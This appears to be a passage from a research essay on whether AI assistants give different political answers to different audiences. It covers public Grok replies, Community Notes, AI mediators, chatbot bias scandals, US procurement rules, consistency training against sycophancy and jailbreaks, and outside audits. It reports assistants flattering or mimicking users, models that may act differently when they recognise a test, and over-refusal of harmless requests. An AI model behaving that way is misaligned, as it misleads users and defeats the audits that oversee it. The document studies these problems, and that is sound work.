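When an assistant answers in a public thread, people on both sides can read the same answer, and each side knows the other can read it too. If the assistant flatters the person who asked, their opponents can see it, so the mutual discipline Farrell and Gibbons describe can work. In a private chat, opponents see only what the user chooses to show them.

Outsiders can also inspect public replies without simulating users or recruiting volunteers. *Who gets Grokked the most* describes a tracker, run by the news site Indicator, that shows which posts attract the most requests to Grok, along with the typical reply and any attached correction.

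Most of these replies have hardly any audience, though. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) examined 169,137 exchanges from the spring of 2025. About 80 percent took place in existing threads, but X displayed the median reply only 44 times, and it received no likes, reposts or replies. A reply like that can still settle an argument between the two people who see it, but it can't do much to give a wider public a common set of facts.

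A public setting doesn't remove the asker's influence either, since two people can tag Grok under the same post with differently loaded questions. The Indian fact-checking site Alt News observes in *You know nothing, Grok* that Grok almost always mimics the user's tone and language. This mimicry could be harmless if the verdict stays the same. The most useful test would ask one model identical questions from identical accounts, in public and in private, but no published study seems to have done this.

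### Notes that both sides have to approve

Community Notes, X's other fact-checking system, makes acceptance by opponents a condition of publication. Volunteers write short notes with sources on misleading posts, and other volunteers rate them. X shows a note to the public only if people who usually disagree both find it helpful. In simplified form, the algorithm models each rating as

rating = μ + *i*<sub>rater</sub> + *i*<sub>note</sub> + *f*<sub>rater</sub> × *f*<sub>note</sub>.

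Here μ is the average rating, *i*<sub>rater</sub> is how generous the rater tends to be, and the two *f* terms place the rater and the note on a spectrum that in practice runs from left to right. The product of the *f* terms accounts for approval that comes from shared politics. The remaining term, *i*<sub>note</sub>, is the note's helpfulness score, and X publishes the note if the score is high enough.

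Suppose 90 left-leaning raters all find a note helpful and 10 right-leaning raters all find it unhelpful. It would get 90 percent in a simple vote. If μ and the raters' generosity are zero and the two groups are at −1 and +1, the note's own score is only 0.5. A note that 80 percent of each group found helpful would score 0.8.

X lets AI systems as well as people write Community Notes, but human volunteers still decide which notes appear, according to *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026). For *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026), Li and Bakker ran their own AI writer on X for three months from November 2025. Grok searched for evidence, instructed to find sources across the political spectrum, and a small OpenAI model wrote the notes. Li and Bakker compared the AI writer's 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same set of posts, using 108,169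 ratings from 42,521 people.

Raters on the left, in the center and on the right all rated the AI notes higher on average. On a scale from 0 (not helpful) to 1 (helpful), Li and Bakker's model estimates the advantage at about 0.10 among neutral and left-leaning raters but only about 0.01 among right-leaning ones. Raters were more likely to credit the AI notes with good sources and unbiased language, but also more likely to call them unnecessary, often because the AI had corrected a joke.

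However, a smaller share of the AI notes was published (13 percent, against 18 percent of the human ones). This comparison is unfair to the AI notes because the AI could write about a post only after enough users had flagged it. Its notes tended to appear later and get fewer ratings, and the algorithm gives lower scores to notes with few ratings. When Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher (0.21 against 0.18), and the shares that would have been published no longer differed significantly.

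The trial shows that an AI can write a single text that people with opposing politics find helpful, but an ordinary assistant may not do so in a private chat, where nobody on the other side rates the answer. Cross-party approval also isn't a reliable measure of accuracy, because a correct note stays hidden if one side rejects it.

Requiring approval is also slow, and leaves most disputes without a published note. Bobek and colleagues found that people had written notes on only 4.9 percent of the posts that users asked Grok about. When a note was published on one of these posts, it took a median of 21 hours, while Grok typically answered within three minutes of a request.

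Grok may be weakening Community Notes, the slower system. Zhou and Hou found that contributors, notes, ratings and requests for notes all fell below their expected levels in the three months after Grok's launch, according to Indicator's *Grok, is this true?* The timing doesn't prove that Grok caused the fall. If it did, users are replacing notes that need their opponents' approval with Grok's answers, which don't.

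### The Habermas Machine and its successors

Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, presented in 2024, gives deliberating groups a text that both sides help to approve. One language model drafts candidate statements from the members' written opinions, and another predicts how strongly the members would endorse them. The system then revises the statements after criticism from the group.

Researchers tested an AI mediator with 5,734 UK residents in 2023, using Chinchilla, a language model that is now very old. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators about 56 percent of the time. According to *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026), they also rated its statements higher for clarity and fairness, and their views moved closer together than in discussions without a mediator. The revised statements included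 criticisms from the minority instead of only restating the majority's opinion.

Such a statement gives the group common ground, but it shows only what the group can accept, which may be false. If the group agreed that California's wage law eliminated no jobs, that agreement would not make any economist's estimate more reliable.

*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* describes Volpe's objection that optimizing for agreement may conflict with people's freedom to reason together. Volpe also argues that the philosopher Jürgen Habermas never made consensus the purpose of deliberation. *AI and Democratic Publics* argues that research on AI and democracy focuses too much on small deliberating groups, and should study how AI affects the lasting publics that shape collective behavior.

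The system can also record a group's disagreements, so consensus doesn't have to be the goal. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* suggests using that record as an agenda for a later discussion or a vote. In the minimum wage debate, the record would probably be a better reference than a compromise, since both sides could use it to see whether they disagree about job losses or about how much those losses matter.

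Later projects have mostly tried to involve more people. A mediator can process thousands of opinions, but participants still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. *Habermolt* (2026) therefore proposes AI representatives that deliberate on people's behalf. This saves effort but could remove much of the common ground, because people who leave the discussion to their representatives may never read what their opponents argued.

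### Classes on disputed topics

There is very little evidence from education. Researchers don't seem to have tested whether an assistant works as a common source for a class studying a disputed topic, as a textbook or a set of readings might. Studies of tutoring can show whether individual students learn more, but a class discussion also depends on whether students who disagree have the same facts.

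Having students consult assistants separately raises some concern, because MIT researchers found that models were less accurate for users with weaker English, and students in a single class may differ widely in their English. A teacher can avoid the problem by asking the question once and showing everyone the answer. To find out whether the assistant's consistency matters, researchers could compare classes that share one answer with classes whose students each ask on their own accounts, then test whether students on opposite sides can state the same facts and each other's best arguments.

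## How the public and politicians react when differing answers come to light

An assistant's private answers become a public matter when somebody compares two of them. The answers may be about rival politicians, come from successive versions of the assistant, be in different languages, or have been given to different people. Only the last two kinds of comparison concern audience consistency, but most of the scandals so far have been about rival politicians, and politicians have mostly had that comparison in mind when writing rules.

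### Rival politicians

In September 2024 people posted videos of themselves asking Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, why they should vote for Donald Trump. Alexa replied that it couldn't promote a candidate. When they asked the same question about Kamala Harris, it gave reasons. Trump's campaign accused Amazon of interfering in the election. Amazon called the difference an error and quickly fixed it.

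Google had faced similar trouble in India that February. A user posted screenshots in which Gemini wrote that some experts had called Prime Minister Narendra Modi's policies fascist, but avoided the same question about Trump. A government minister said the answer broke Indian law, and Google said it had worked quickly to address the problem. In March the government told platforms to get its permission before releasing untested or unreliable AI models, but it dropped that requirement two weeks later.

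In July 2025 Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, sent a written demand to Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI about chatbots that had ranked Trump last. The Jerusalem Post reported that the prompt was "Rank the last five presidents from best to worst, specifically regarding antisemitism". Bailey called the result censorship. In a statement from his office, he based the demand on his power to protect consumers from fraud and false advertising.

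Any ranking has to put somebody last, and there is no agreed way to measure presidents on antisemitism, so it is hard to see how the answer could count as false advertising. Bailey's complaint also conflicted with another from his own party. Representative Jim Jordan had subpoenaed 16 technology companies to find out whether the Biden administration had pressed them to censor their AI products. Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump* calls Bailey's claim related but logically opposite, since he thought the companies weren't censoring their models enough about Trump.

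None of these complaints was about chatbots tailoring their answers to different users. The chatbots could have been consistent across audiences, giving every user in Missouri the same ranking.

### Why one person can start a scandal

The scandals mostly involve rival politicians, probably because one person can expose the contrast in a minute by asking two questions that differ only in the name and posting both answers. Anyone who doubts the result can repeat the test, and supporters of the politician who comes off worse are ready to complain.

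Tailoring is much harder to expose. At least two people with different politics have to ask the same question in the same words and compare the answers, which most people have no reason to do.

Trump's July 2025 executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), gives examples that fit this explanation, since one user working alone could have captured any of them. One AI model changed the race or sex of historical figures in images. Another refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people, but made them for people of other races. A third said that a user should not "misgender" someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse.

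A screenshot is weaker evidence of bias than it looks, however. Suppose an assistant randomly refuses one in ten requests for reasons to vote for a candidate. If 1,000 people each ask about Trump and Harris, about 90 will get reasons for Harris and a refusal for Trump, and about 90 will get the reverse. Each party could then post dozens of genuine screenshots that seem to show bias against its candidate, even though the assistant favors neither. Amazon's admission suggests that Alexa's unequal treatment was real, but few companies make such admissions.

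### Successive versions

Users can also expose a change between versions fairly easily, by saving an old answer and asking the question again. Elon Musk announced Grok's change himself when he promised in July 2025 to fix its answer about the biggest threat to Western civilization. The New York Times then put political questions to the May and July versions of Grok. More than half of the answers had moved to the right, especially on government and the economy, according to Brookings.

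The strongest official complaint came from a coalition of civil society groups. The coalition told the White House budget office that buying Grok violated Trump's own order, as Hickok (2026) explains in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*. Its examples included Grok's claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa and statements that appeared to question the Holocaust's death toll. Hickok, whose organization belonged to the coalition, writes that the administration kept expanding Grok's use anyway, including on a Defense Department platform that more than 3 million people can access.

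Changes that favor neither party attract less anger, even when users lose answers they could previously get. When Brookings gave political quizzes to two versions of Claude, Sonnet 4 regularly answered and added context, while Sonnet 4.5 often refused despite repeated requests. Brookings thinks Anthropic may have added safeguards.

Releasing a new version to everyone at once does not tailor answers to different audiences. But if one person asked Grok a question in May and another asked it in July, after an update, each could accurately cite its answer against the other.

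### English and Spanish

Comparing answers in two languages requires reading both, which may be why researchers have exposed more of these differences than users have. Before the 2026 midterms, de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026), in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, tested six default consumer models for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism and disinformation. Greenwood (2026) summarizes the results in *Voters Are Asking AI About Elections. The Results Are Mixed*. On ordinary questions about voting, 29 percent of the English answers and 55 percent of the Spanish answers were incomplete, inaccurate or outdated.

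The gap varied by model. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave complete and accurate answers 89 percent of the time in English and 82 percent in Spanish. Meta's Muse Spark fell from 61 percent in English to less than 40 percent in Spanish. Even in English, it twice gave the wrong date for Election Day.

The researchers also asked leading questions, such as how many noncitizens vote in Ohio without getting caught. The models responded almost the same way in both languages, rejecting the premise in 91 percent of English answers and 89 percent of Spanish ones, and supporting it in about 1 and 2 percent. So while Spanish speakers got worse practical information, they did not get a different political message.

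An assistant that treats every politician alike could still fail voters in this way. The study also found that models that cost less per query tended to give less complete answers, so people who don't pay for a subscription are more likely to get poor guidance on how to vote.

No attorney general seems to have taken up a case over a wrong election date, though it would be much easier for a consumer protection office than one over a ranking of presidents.

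### America.gov and the 2020 election

The most prominent case of different people getting different answers involved a US government chatbot. Trump launched America.gov on September 29, 2026, to help people find federal information and services. On the first day, its chatbot contradicted him about the 2020 election. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, posted a screenshot on X and called it "a straight answer from someone in the Trump administration", according to The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026).

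The remark was a joke, but it also explains why the answer was useful to Schiff. A chatbot from Trump's administration had no obvious reason to favor Joe Biden, so Trump's supporters would have found its answer harder to dismiss than one from a Democratic source.

While Trump was still speaking at the launch, reporters asked the chatbot about the 2020 election again, and it now replied that it couldn't answer "political questions". It gave the same reply about Trump's impeachments and felony convictions, as Weissert (2026) reported in *Trump's new AI website America.gov said Biden won 2020*.

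Staff at the news site Axios compared results the next day. In *Trump's AI bot gives mixed answers on 2020 election, Jan. 6*, Lotz (2026) describes getting a refusal at about 9:15 a.m. An editor in New Jersey also got refusals, but the chatbot told a colleague in Arkansas that Biden had won. By the time the article appeared that afternoon, the chatbot was answering Lotz again. It did address another awkward subject that day, rejecting Trump's claim that inflation under Biden was the worst ever.

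The White House said only that it would continue to update the site. Whether officials had changed the chatbot's settings remained unclear.

Nothing in the reports suggests that the chatbot knew or guessed anyone's politics, although its answers looked tailored. Lotz got answers, then refusals, then answers again, which the asker's identity can't explain. Experts offered Axios several other explanations. David Nesting, a former federal technology official, suggested that the question might be close to what the model treats as too political, so that chance determines whether it answers. America.gov also runs on both Gemini and Grok, which may differ on what counts as too political. Rumman Chowdhury, who directs the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, agreed that chance could be responsible, but thought hidden guardrails might also be pushing the output toward what the president wants.

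Chance could easily have produced the split in the newsroom. If the chatbot refused half of all requests at random, four colleagues who each asked once would get a mixture of answers and refusals 87.5 percent of the time. Chance is a weaker explanation for the timing, because the refusals began during the launch event and had stopped for Lotz by the following afternoon. A temporary change in the chatbot's instructions would explain the timing better, though a handful of reporters' queries is very little evidence. Wording may also have mattered. An Axios journalist in Florida, using a private browser window, got different responses to two versions of the question.

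Stored answers are another possible explanation, and they make the case hard to test. America.gov may store an answer for up to two hours and show it to later users. A single chance refusal could then reach everyone who types the same words during that time. Someone who repeated the question ten times in an hour might see ten copies of one refusal and conclude that the chatbot always refuses. A sound test would spread the repeats over several days and alternate between askers with different politics.

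Why the answers differ hardly matters to two people in an argument. Someone who saw Schiff's screenshot and checked it the next morning could have got a refusal, and might reasonably have suspected the screenshot was fake.

### Whether the rules would detect tailoring

Trump's 2025 order covers language models that federal agencies buy. When he signed it, he said Americans didn't want "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI models, according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025). Its first principle requires models to be truthful when users want facts or analysis, and to acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Its second requires models to be neutral, and bars developers from intentionally building partisan judgments into their outputs unless those judgments are "prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the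 end user".

That exception allows a lot of tailoring. Suppose an assistant tells conservatives that California's $20 fast-food wage did more harm than good, and tells liberals the opposite. The developer could argue that each user prompted the judgment by revealing their politics, and that it never intended the answers to differ.

The truthfulness principle is more useful because if an assistant tells one person that the law cut jobs and another that it didn't, one of the statements must be false. But it would be hard to apply to an assistant that only chose different true facts for each user.

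Russell Vought, the director of the White House budget office, issued the detailed guidance in December 2025. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) requires agencies to ask vendors for an acceptable use policy, a summary document about the model or its data, user guides, and a way for users to report answers that break the principles. Agencies had until March 11, 2026, to update their purchasing policies. The guidance expires after two years unless the budget office extends it.

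An agency that wants more assurance may also ask for the results of the vendor's own bias tests. Vought's example is a test with pairs of prompts on political topics. The prompts in a pair typically differ in the politician or the slant of the question, as in a more careful version of the Alexa screenshot. An assistant that tells all users what they want to hear may well pass this test if the tester never reveals any political views. The guidance doesn't mention a test that keeps the question the same and changes the asker.

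It comes closest when it says that agencies will sometimes need to compare a model's performance across languages, which could reveal a gap like the one between English and Spanish election answers. Under the current rules, agencies could also ask vendors to test whether answers change with the asker's politics.

Hickok mainly objects that vendors test themselves and can tune their models to do well on popular benchmarks. Existing contracts may also remain unchanged, because agencies have to amend them only "to the extent practicable". xAI signed an 18-month contract in September 2025 to supply Grok for 42 cents per agency.

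Hickok also criticizes the reporting system, in which complaints usually go to the vendor and stay out of public view, and wants the public to be able to see them. This would be especially useful for detecting tailoring. Users can report only the answers they see, and they will seldom find anything wrong with an answer tailored to them. With public reports, people in different places could discover that the same question had produced different answers.

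The rules would do little about a case like America.gov. A refusal isn't a false statement, so it doesn't clearly break the truthfulness principle. An agency can ask a vendor to disclose the instructions it gives a model, but the guidance doesn't require anyone to publish them, so users still couldn't tell whether a block was deliberate or accidental.

State attorneys general have come closer to addressing what causes AI to tailor its answers. In December 2025, dozens of them from both parties wrote to OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic, Apple and other companies about "sycophantic and delusional" outputs, as reported in Gizmodo's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Others Receive Warning Letter from Dozens of State Attorneys General*. They asked for safety tests, staff training, recall procedures, permanent on-screen warnings and independent audits, according to Fox Rothschild's *40 State AGs Warn Against Delusional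 LLM Outputs* (2025).

The attorneys general were mainly worried about harm to users, especially children, rather than about public debate. An auditor with that concern might read conversations one at a time, looking for cases where the chatbot encourages a delusion. The same auditor could detect political tailoring by repeating each conversation with a user who holds the opposite view, but the letter's demands don't specify this. The on-screen warnings would probably achieve less, since the banner that Ibrahim and colleagues tested had a weak effect.

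Jordan's subpoenas couldn't detect tailoring because he was looking for government pressure on companies rather than at the answers their models gave. The recent foreign actions that Hickok mentions, an investigation of xAI in Europe and the removal of Grok from parts of the Asian market, also reveal little about tailoring because they mostly concerned sexualized images of real people.

### Press and polling before the midterms

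Press coverage of chatbots before the November 2026 elections concentrated on mistakes. In May, Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reported a study by Forum AI, which had asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news. About 90 percent of the answers on elections failed on at least one of accuracy, bias and choice of sources, and nearly 36 percent contained a factual error. Because the 90 percent figure combines all three kinds of failure, it is a poor measure of how misleading the answers were. Neither figure measures whether different people got different answers to the same question.

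Most of the news about differing answers has come from researchers rather than users or campaigns. In September, Hsu wrote a New York Times article about an MIT project, under a headline saying that answers can vary by user. Chara Podimata, one of the project's leaders, said we know relatively little about how AI's political information differs with users' demographics, politics and location. Academics also conducted the Princeton audit of real ChatGPT accounts.

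Podimata also worked on the earlier MIT study of the 2024 campaign. Its lead author, Sarah Cen, recommended that developers avoid personalized answers to political questions, start with a fairly generic one and let the conversation develop from there, according to Kulp (2025), in *MIT researchers studied 16 million election-related AI responses*. This is sensible advice for an opening answer, but Timoneda's results on abortion showed that the later conversation needs monitoring too.

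Polls show how many people might come across such differences. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (caucusai, 2026) reports on a May 2026 Change Research survey of 1,892 people, weighted to represent registered voters. Fifteen percent planned to get political information from chatbots, while 68 percent expected to use news articles to learn about candidates. Many more than 15 percent will see AI summaries in Google's search results without seeking them out. Young voters and voters of color were the most likely to plan on using chatbots. If many voters of color ask in Spanish, some of the people who rely on chatbots most are also getting the chatbots' least accurate answers.

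Pollsters don't seem to have asked voters how they would react if they learned that an assistant had given their opponents a different answer. The recorded reactions come mostly from politicians, campaigns and journalists, who have professional reasons to make a public issue of a chatbot's answers. Schiff praised America.gov for an answer that embarrassed Trump, and Bailey threatened four companies over a ranking that also embarrassed him. Neither reaction is good evidence of what an ordinary voter would think of an assistant that agreed with everyone.

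## Whether consistency can be trained and checked from outside

US purchasing rules don't require vendors to test whether an assistant's answers change with the asker, so users depend on what developers promise and what outsiders can check. Timoneda considers OpenAI's December 2025 *Model Spec* and Anthropic's November 2025 post on political even-handedness to be the two most explicit public statements on how assistants should handle politics. He consulted both in July 2026. Neither covers how a model should treat a user whose politics it has inferred.

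### What developers promise

OpenAI's rules come close to promising consistency across audiences. Under the October 2025 *Model Spec*, the facts in an answer should not change with the phrasing of the question. Another rule forbids steering users through selective emphasis, but only when the model is pursuing its own agenda, and a model that echoes its user arguably has no agenda. A fairness rule requires the same standards in similar cases. In OpenAI's example, a user submits the same proof of the Pythagorean theorem twice, first as Mike's work and then as Maria's, and both must get the same score. But Mike and Maria are the user's students, so the example doesn't cover different users asking the same question. The rule also concerns demographic details and protected traits, which usually don't include political party.

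In March 2026, OpenAI went further, writing in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* that defaults such as truthfulness and objectivity "shouldn't quietly drift based on vibes". A user who wants a different factual stance should have to ask for it, so that the change is visible. Applied to politics, this would rule out tailoring answers to a user's views without the user knowing. But OpenAI adds that the *Model Spec* describes the model, not the whole product, which also includes memory and custom instructions. Those are two of the main ways a user's politics can reach the model.

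OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec on October 29, 2026, reorganized around five values (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). A new subsection explains how conversations and memories should inform the model's understanding of people's intentions and preferences, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) summarizes several new pages on the subject, under which the model should adjust to a user's history without overgeneralizing from it and work the information in silently or naturally where possible.

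The warning against overgeneralizing could stop a model from assuming that a restaurant owner votes Republican. But when a model uses context silently, users can't tell that it has tailored an answer. This guidance might permit political tailoring if a party leaning counts as a preference to accommodate. Mowshowitz finds the hierarchy of rules essentially unchanged, so a user's history alone still shouldn't override the stronger rules.

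Anthropic's counterpart to the *Model Spec* is its constitution, which Mowshowitz says emphasizes character and virtue more than rules. Outsiders can probably check an answer against a rule more easily than against a virtue. A short rule could cover the gap by requiring the model to give the same facts, confidence and verdict on a contested question whatever it has inferred about the user's politics, unless the user asks for a particular perspective.

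### What developers test

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published tests for political bias, but Timoneda points out that these vary the slant of the prompt rather than the user. OpenAI rewords its prompts with different slants. Anthropic asks for opposing positions in paired prompts, which might mean one essay for the $20 wage and one against it. Each test uses a single message, so the model has little chance to learn about the user. Like the paired prompts in the White House guidance, these tests could miss an assistant that flatters everyone. Either company could detect such an assistant by running its test three times, once with a liberal user's history, once with a conservative user's history and once with no history.

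In March 2026 OpenAI also released Model Spec Evals, a set of scenarios meant to cover as many of the *Model Spec*'s statements as possible with few examples. A test built from written rules is unlikely to cover users' inferred politics unless one of the rules does.

### Training a model to ignore a cue

Consistency training teaches a model to answer a prompt that contains an irrelevant cue as it would answer the same prompt without one. The most direct method, which Chua and colleagues introduced in 2024, would work like this for a political identity cue:

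1. The developer writes a prompt without the cue, such as "Did California's $20 wage cost jobs?"
2. The model answers it, and the developer keeps this answer as the target.
3. The developer adds the cue: "I own a restaurant and vote Republican. Did California's $20 wage cost jobs?"
4. Training adjusts the model to make the target answer more likely in response to the new prompt.

The quantity that training reduces is

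loss = −Σ<sub>*x*′</sub> log *P*(*y* | *x*′),

where *x*′ is a prompt with the cue, *y* is the target answer and *P* is the probability that the model gives it. If the model would give the target answer 20 percent of the time when it sees the cue, that prompt contributes 1.61 to the loss. Raising the probability to 80 percent reduces the contribution to 0.22. Nobody has to write a model answer, because the model supplies its own.

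*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) compares this method with one that works on the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it reads. The second method penalizes differences between the activations with and without the cue, measured over the text that both prompts end with.

The cue was a user's stated preference for a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question. The table shows the first method's results on MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions. "Resists" is the share of questions on which the model did not choose the user's wrong answer, and "accuracy" is its score when the user suggested no answer.

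| Model | Resists, before | Resists, after | Accuracy, before | Accuracy, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 61.7% | 61.0% | 61.6% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 80.0% | 76.9% | 78.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 74.0% | 65.9% | 66.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 79.5% | 81.4% | 82.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 89.2% | 90.3% | 89.1% |

The four Gemma models improved by 10 to 13 points without losing accuracy. Gemini, the most capable of the five, had less room to improve and gained 3 points. After training, it still chose the user's wrong answer about one time in nine, though it might have made some of those mistakes anyway. Training on activations reduced sycophancy about as well overall.

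The training targets have to come from the model itself. When Irpan and colleagues trained Gemini on answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much older model, Gemini became more sycophantic and its accuracy fell to 66.4 percent.

*Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) reports that researchers have since used consistency training against persona drift, in which a model slips out of its usual character. Consistency is harder to train when the cue is the user's political identity than when it is a wrong answer to an exam question. A paragraph about the minimum wage can be right in many wordings, and training on a single target may teach the wording along with the substance. The cue may also be spread over ten earlier messages. Deleting them would remove the cue, but might also make the user's question unclear.

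### Lost helpfulness and uniform mistakes

Irpan and colleagues also used consistency training against jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request to get past a model's refusals. On one set of these prompts, the first method cut the share that succeeded against Gemini from 67.8 to 2.9 percent. But Gemini also began to refuse harmless requests that looked harmful. The share it answered fell from 98.1 to 73.1 percent on one test and from 89.5 to 77.9 percent on another, though each test had only about 100 prompts. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding examples of harmless requests to the training would solve the problem.

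They also warn that a model may learn to ignore too much. A model trained to disregard everything users say about themselves would answer "Am I owed $20 an hour?" badly, because the answer depends on where the user works. A developer would therefore need some training examples in which a personal detail should change the answer.

The more serious risk is that the model learns to give a bad answer consistently. The method depends on the model already answering well without the cue, and Irpan and colleagues point out that if it doesn't, the training could make it consistently unsafe. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* cites a finding by Africa and Mani that consistency training can worsen problems a model already has.

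Irpan and colleagues avoided this by using only prompts that the model had originally handled safely. On contested questions, people disagree about which original answers are good enough to use. Without a cue about the asker, the models in Törnberg and Schimmel's audit usually answered more like Democrats than Republicans. If a developer used those answers as training targets, Republicans would get them too. The developer should therefore improve the original answers, perhaps by having people from both parties rate them, before training the model to repeat them for everyone.

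### Checking from outside

The cheapest outside check uses a developer's programming interface, which gives researchers the model without most of the product around it. Researchers can randomly assign each simulated user's politics so that the groups don't differ systematically in any other way. They can sometimes also specify a dated version of the model so that others can repeat the test. But this check misses the effects of the product's own instructions, search tools and memory.

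Researchers can test the product itself with scripted accounts. They open ordinary accounts, build an invented history in each, wait for memory to form and then ask every account the same question. They can still assign each account's politics at random. But invented histories are likely to be more political and more coherent than real ones, which could exaggerate tailoring. They will also lack cues that nobody thought to script, such as a past request to edit a church newsletter. A company might also notice a batch of new accounts asking identical questions.

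The Center for Information Technology Policy's audit used the accounts of 160 volunteers, which had real histories. The volunteers installed a web extension that sent the questions through their accounts and recorded the replies. They read every answer before sharing it and could hide any part. This protects privacy, but people may be most likely to hide passages that mention personal details, which could be the best evidence of tailoring. Researchers also can't assign real people's politics, and the center's comparison of answers with memory on and off measures only the effect of memory. The sample was small for studying any one electoral race, with an average of 32 people per state.

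A fourth method would let users check consistency themselves. A developer could publish the answer its assistant gives to a contested question when it knows nothing about the asker, along with the date and model version. Anyone with an account could then compare the answer they get with the published one, which would make a promise of consistency falsifiable. Marchal and colleagues include falsifiability among the properties that should justify trust in an AI source. People on opposing sides of the question could also cite the same published answer.

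Because wording varies by chance, the developer would need to publish several sample answers, or a list of the facts and any verdict that every answer should contain. If enough people checked, they would find even rare departures. For example, if 3 percent of answers gave a different verdict, 100 independent comparisons would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. To find out whether politics caused the differences, researchers would need to know the politics of everyone who checked, including those who found no difference.

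Reference answers would cover only the published questions. An assistant could return the stored text for those and still tailor its answer to the next question to suit the user, and most users would probably never check.

Using several methods can also help find the cause of tailoring. If a model gives everyone the same answers through the programming interface but gives scripted accounts different answers in the product, the developer should first check memory, search and the product's instructions.

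### New releases and recognizable tests

Any audit can go out of date quickly, because developers can repeat the later stages of training with new ratings and rules for each release. Timoneda fixed the rule for choosing models on July 2, 2026, and that rule selected GPT-5.5. A week later, OpenAI began rolling out GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT.

Tracking a model's average position can miss such changes. Timoneda reports that Grok's average stayed flat between Grok 3 and Grok 4.3, although the newer version had stopped accommodating liberals on abortion. Researchers can cheaply repeat a test through the programming interface for every release but can't easily recruit new volunteers each time. Reference answers would stay useful only if the developer updated them with each release and kept the old ones public.

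A model may also behave differently when a prompt looks like a test. The models in Törnberg and Schimmel's audit usually guessed that an anonymous questioner was a researcher or pollster. A model that was even-handed with apparent researchers could pass an audit and still flatter ordinary users. OpenAI's new rules, as quoted by Mowshowitz, require models to treat the side effects of their actions as real even when a task shows signs of being an evaluation. That requirement doesn't clearly cover how a model answers a political question.

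Surveys sent through a programming interface are probably the easiest tests for an assistant to recognize. Tests run through donated accounts should be harder, though carefully worded election questions may still look unlike anything the user normally types. Researchers could measure whether recognizing a test changes the answers by mentioning a study in half of their conversations and keeping everything else the same. If liberals and conservatives got more similar answers when the prompt mentioned a study, the audit would be underestimating how much the assistant tailors its answers in ordinary use.
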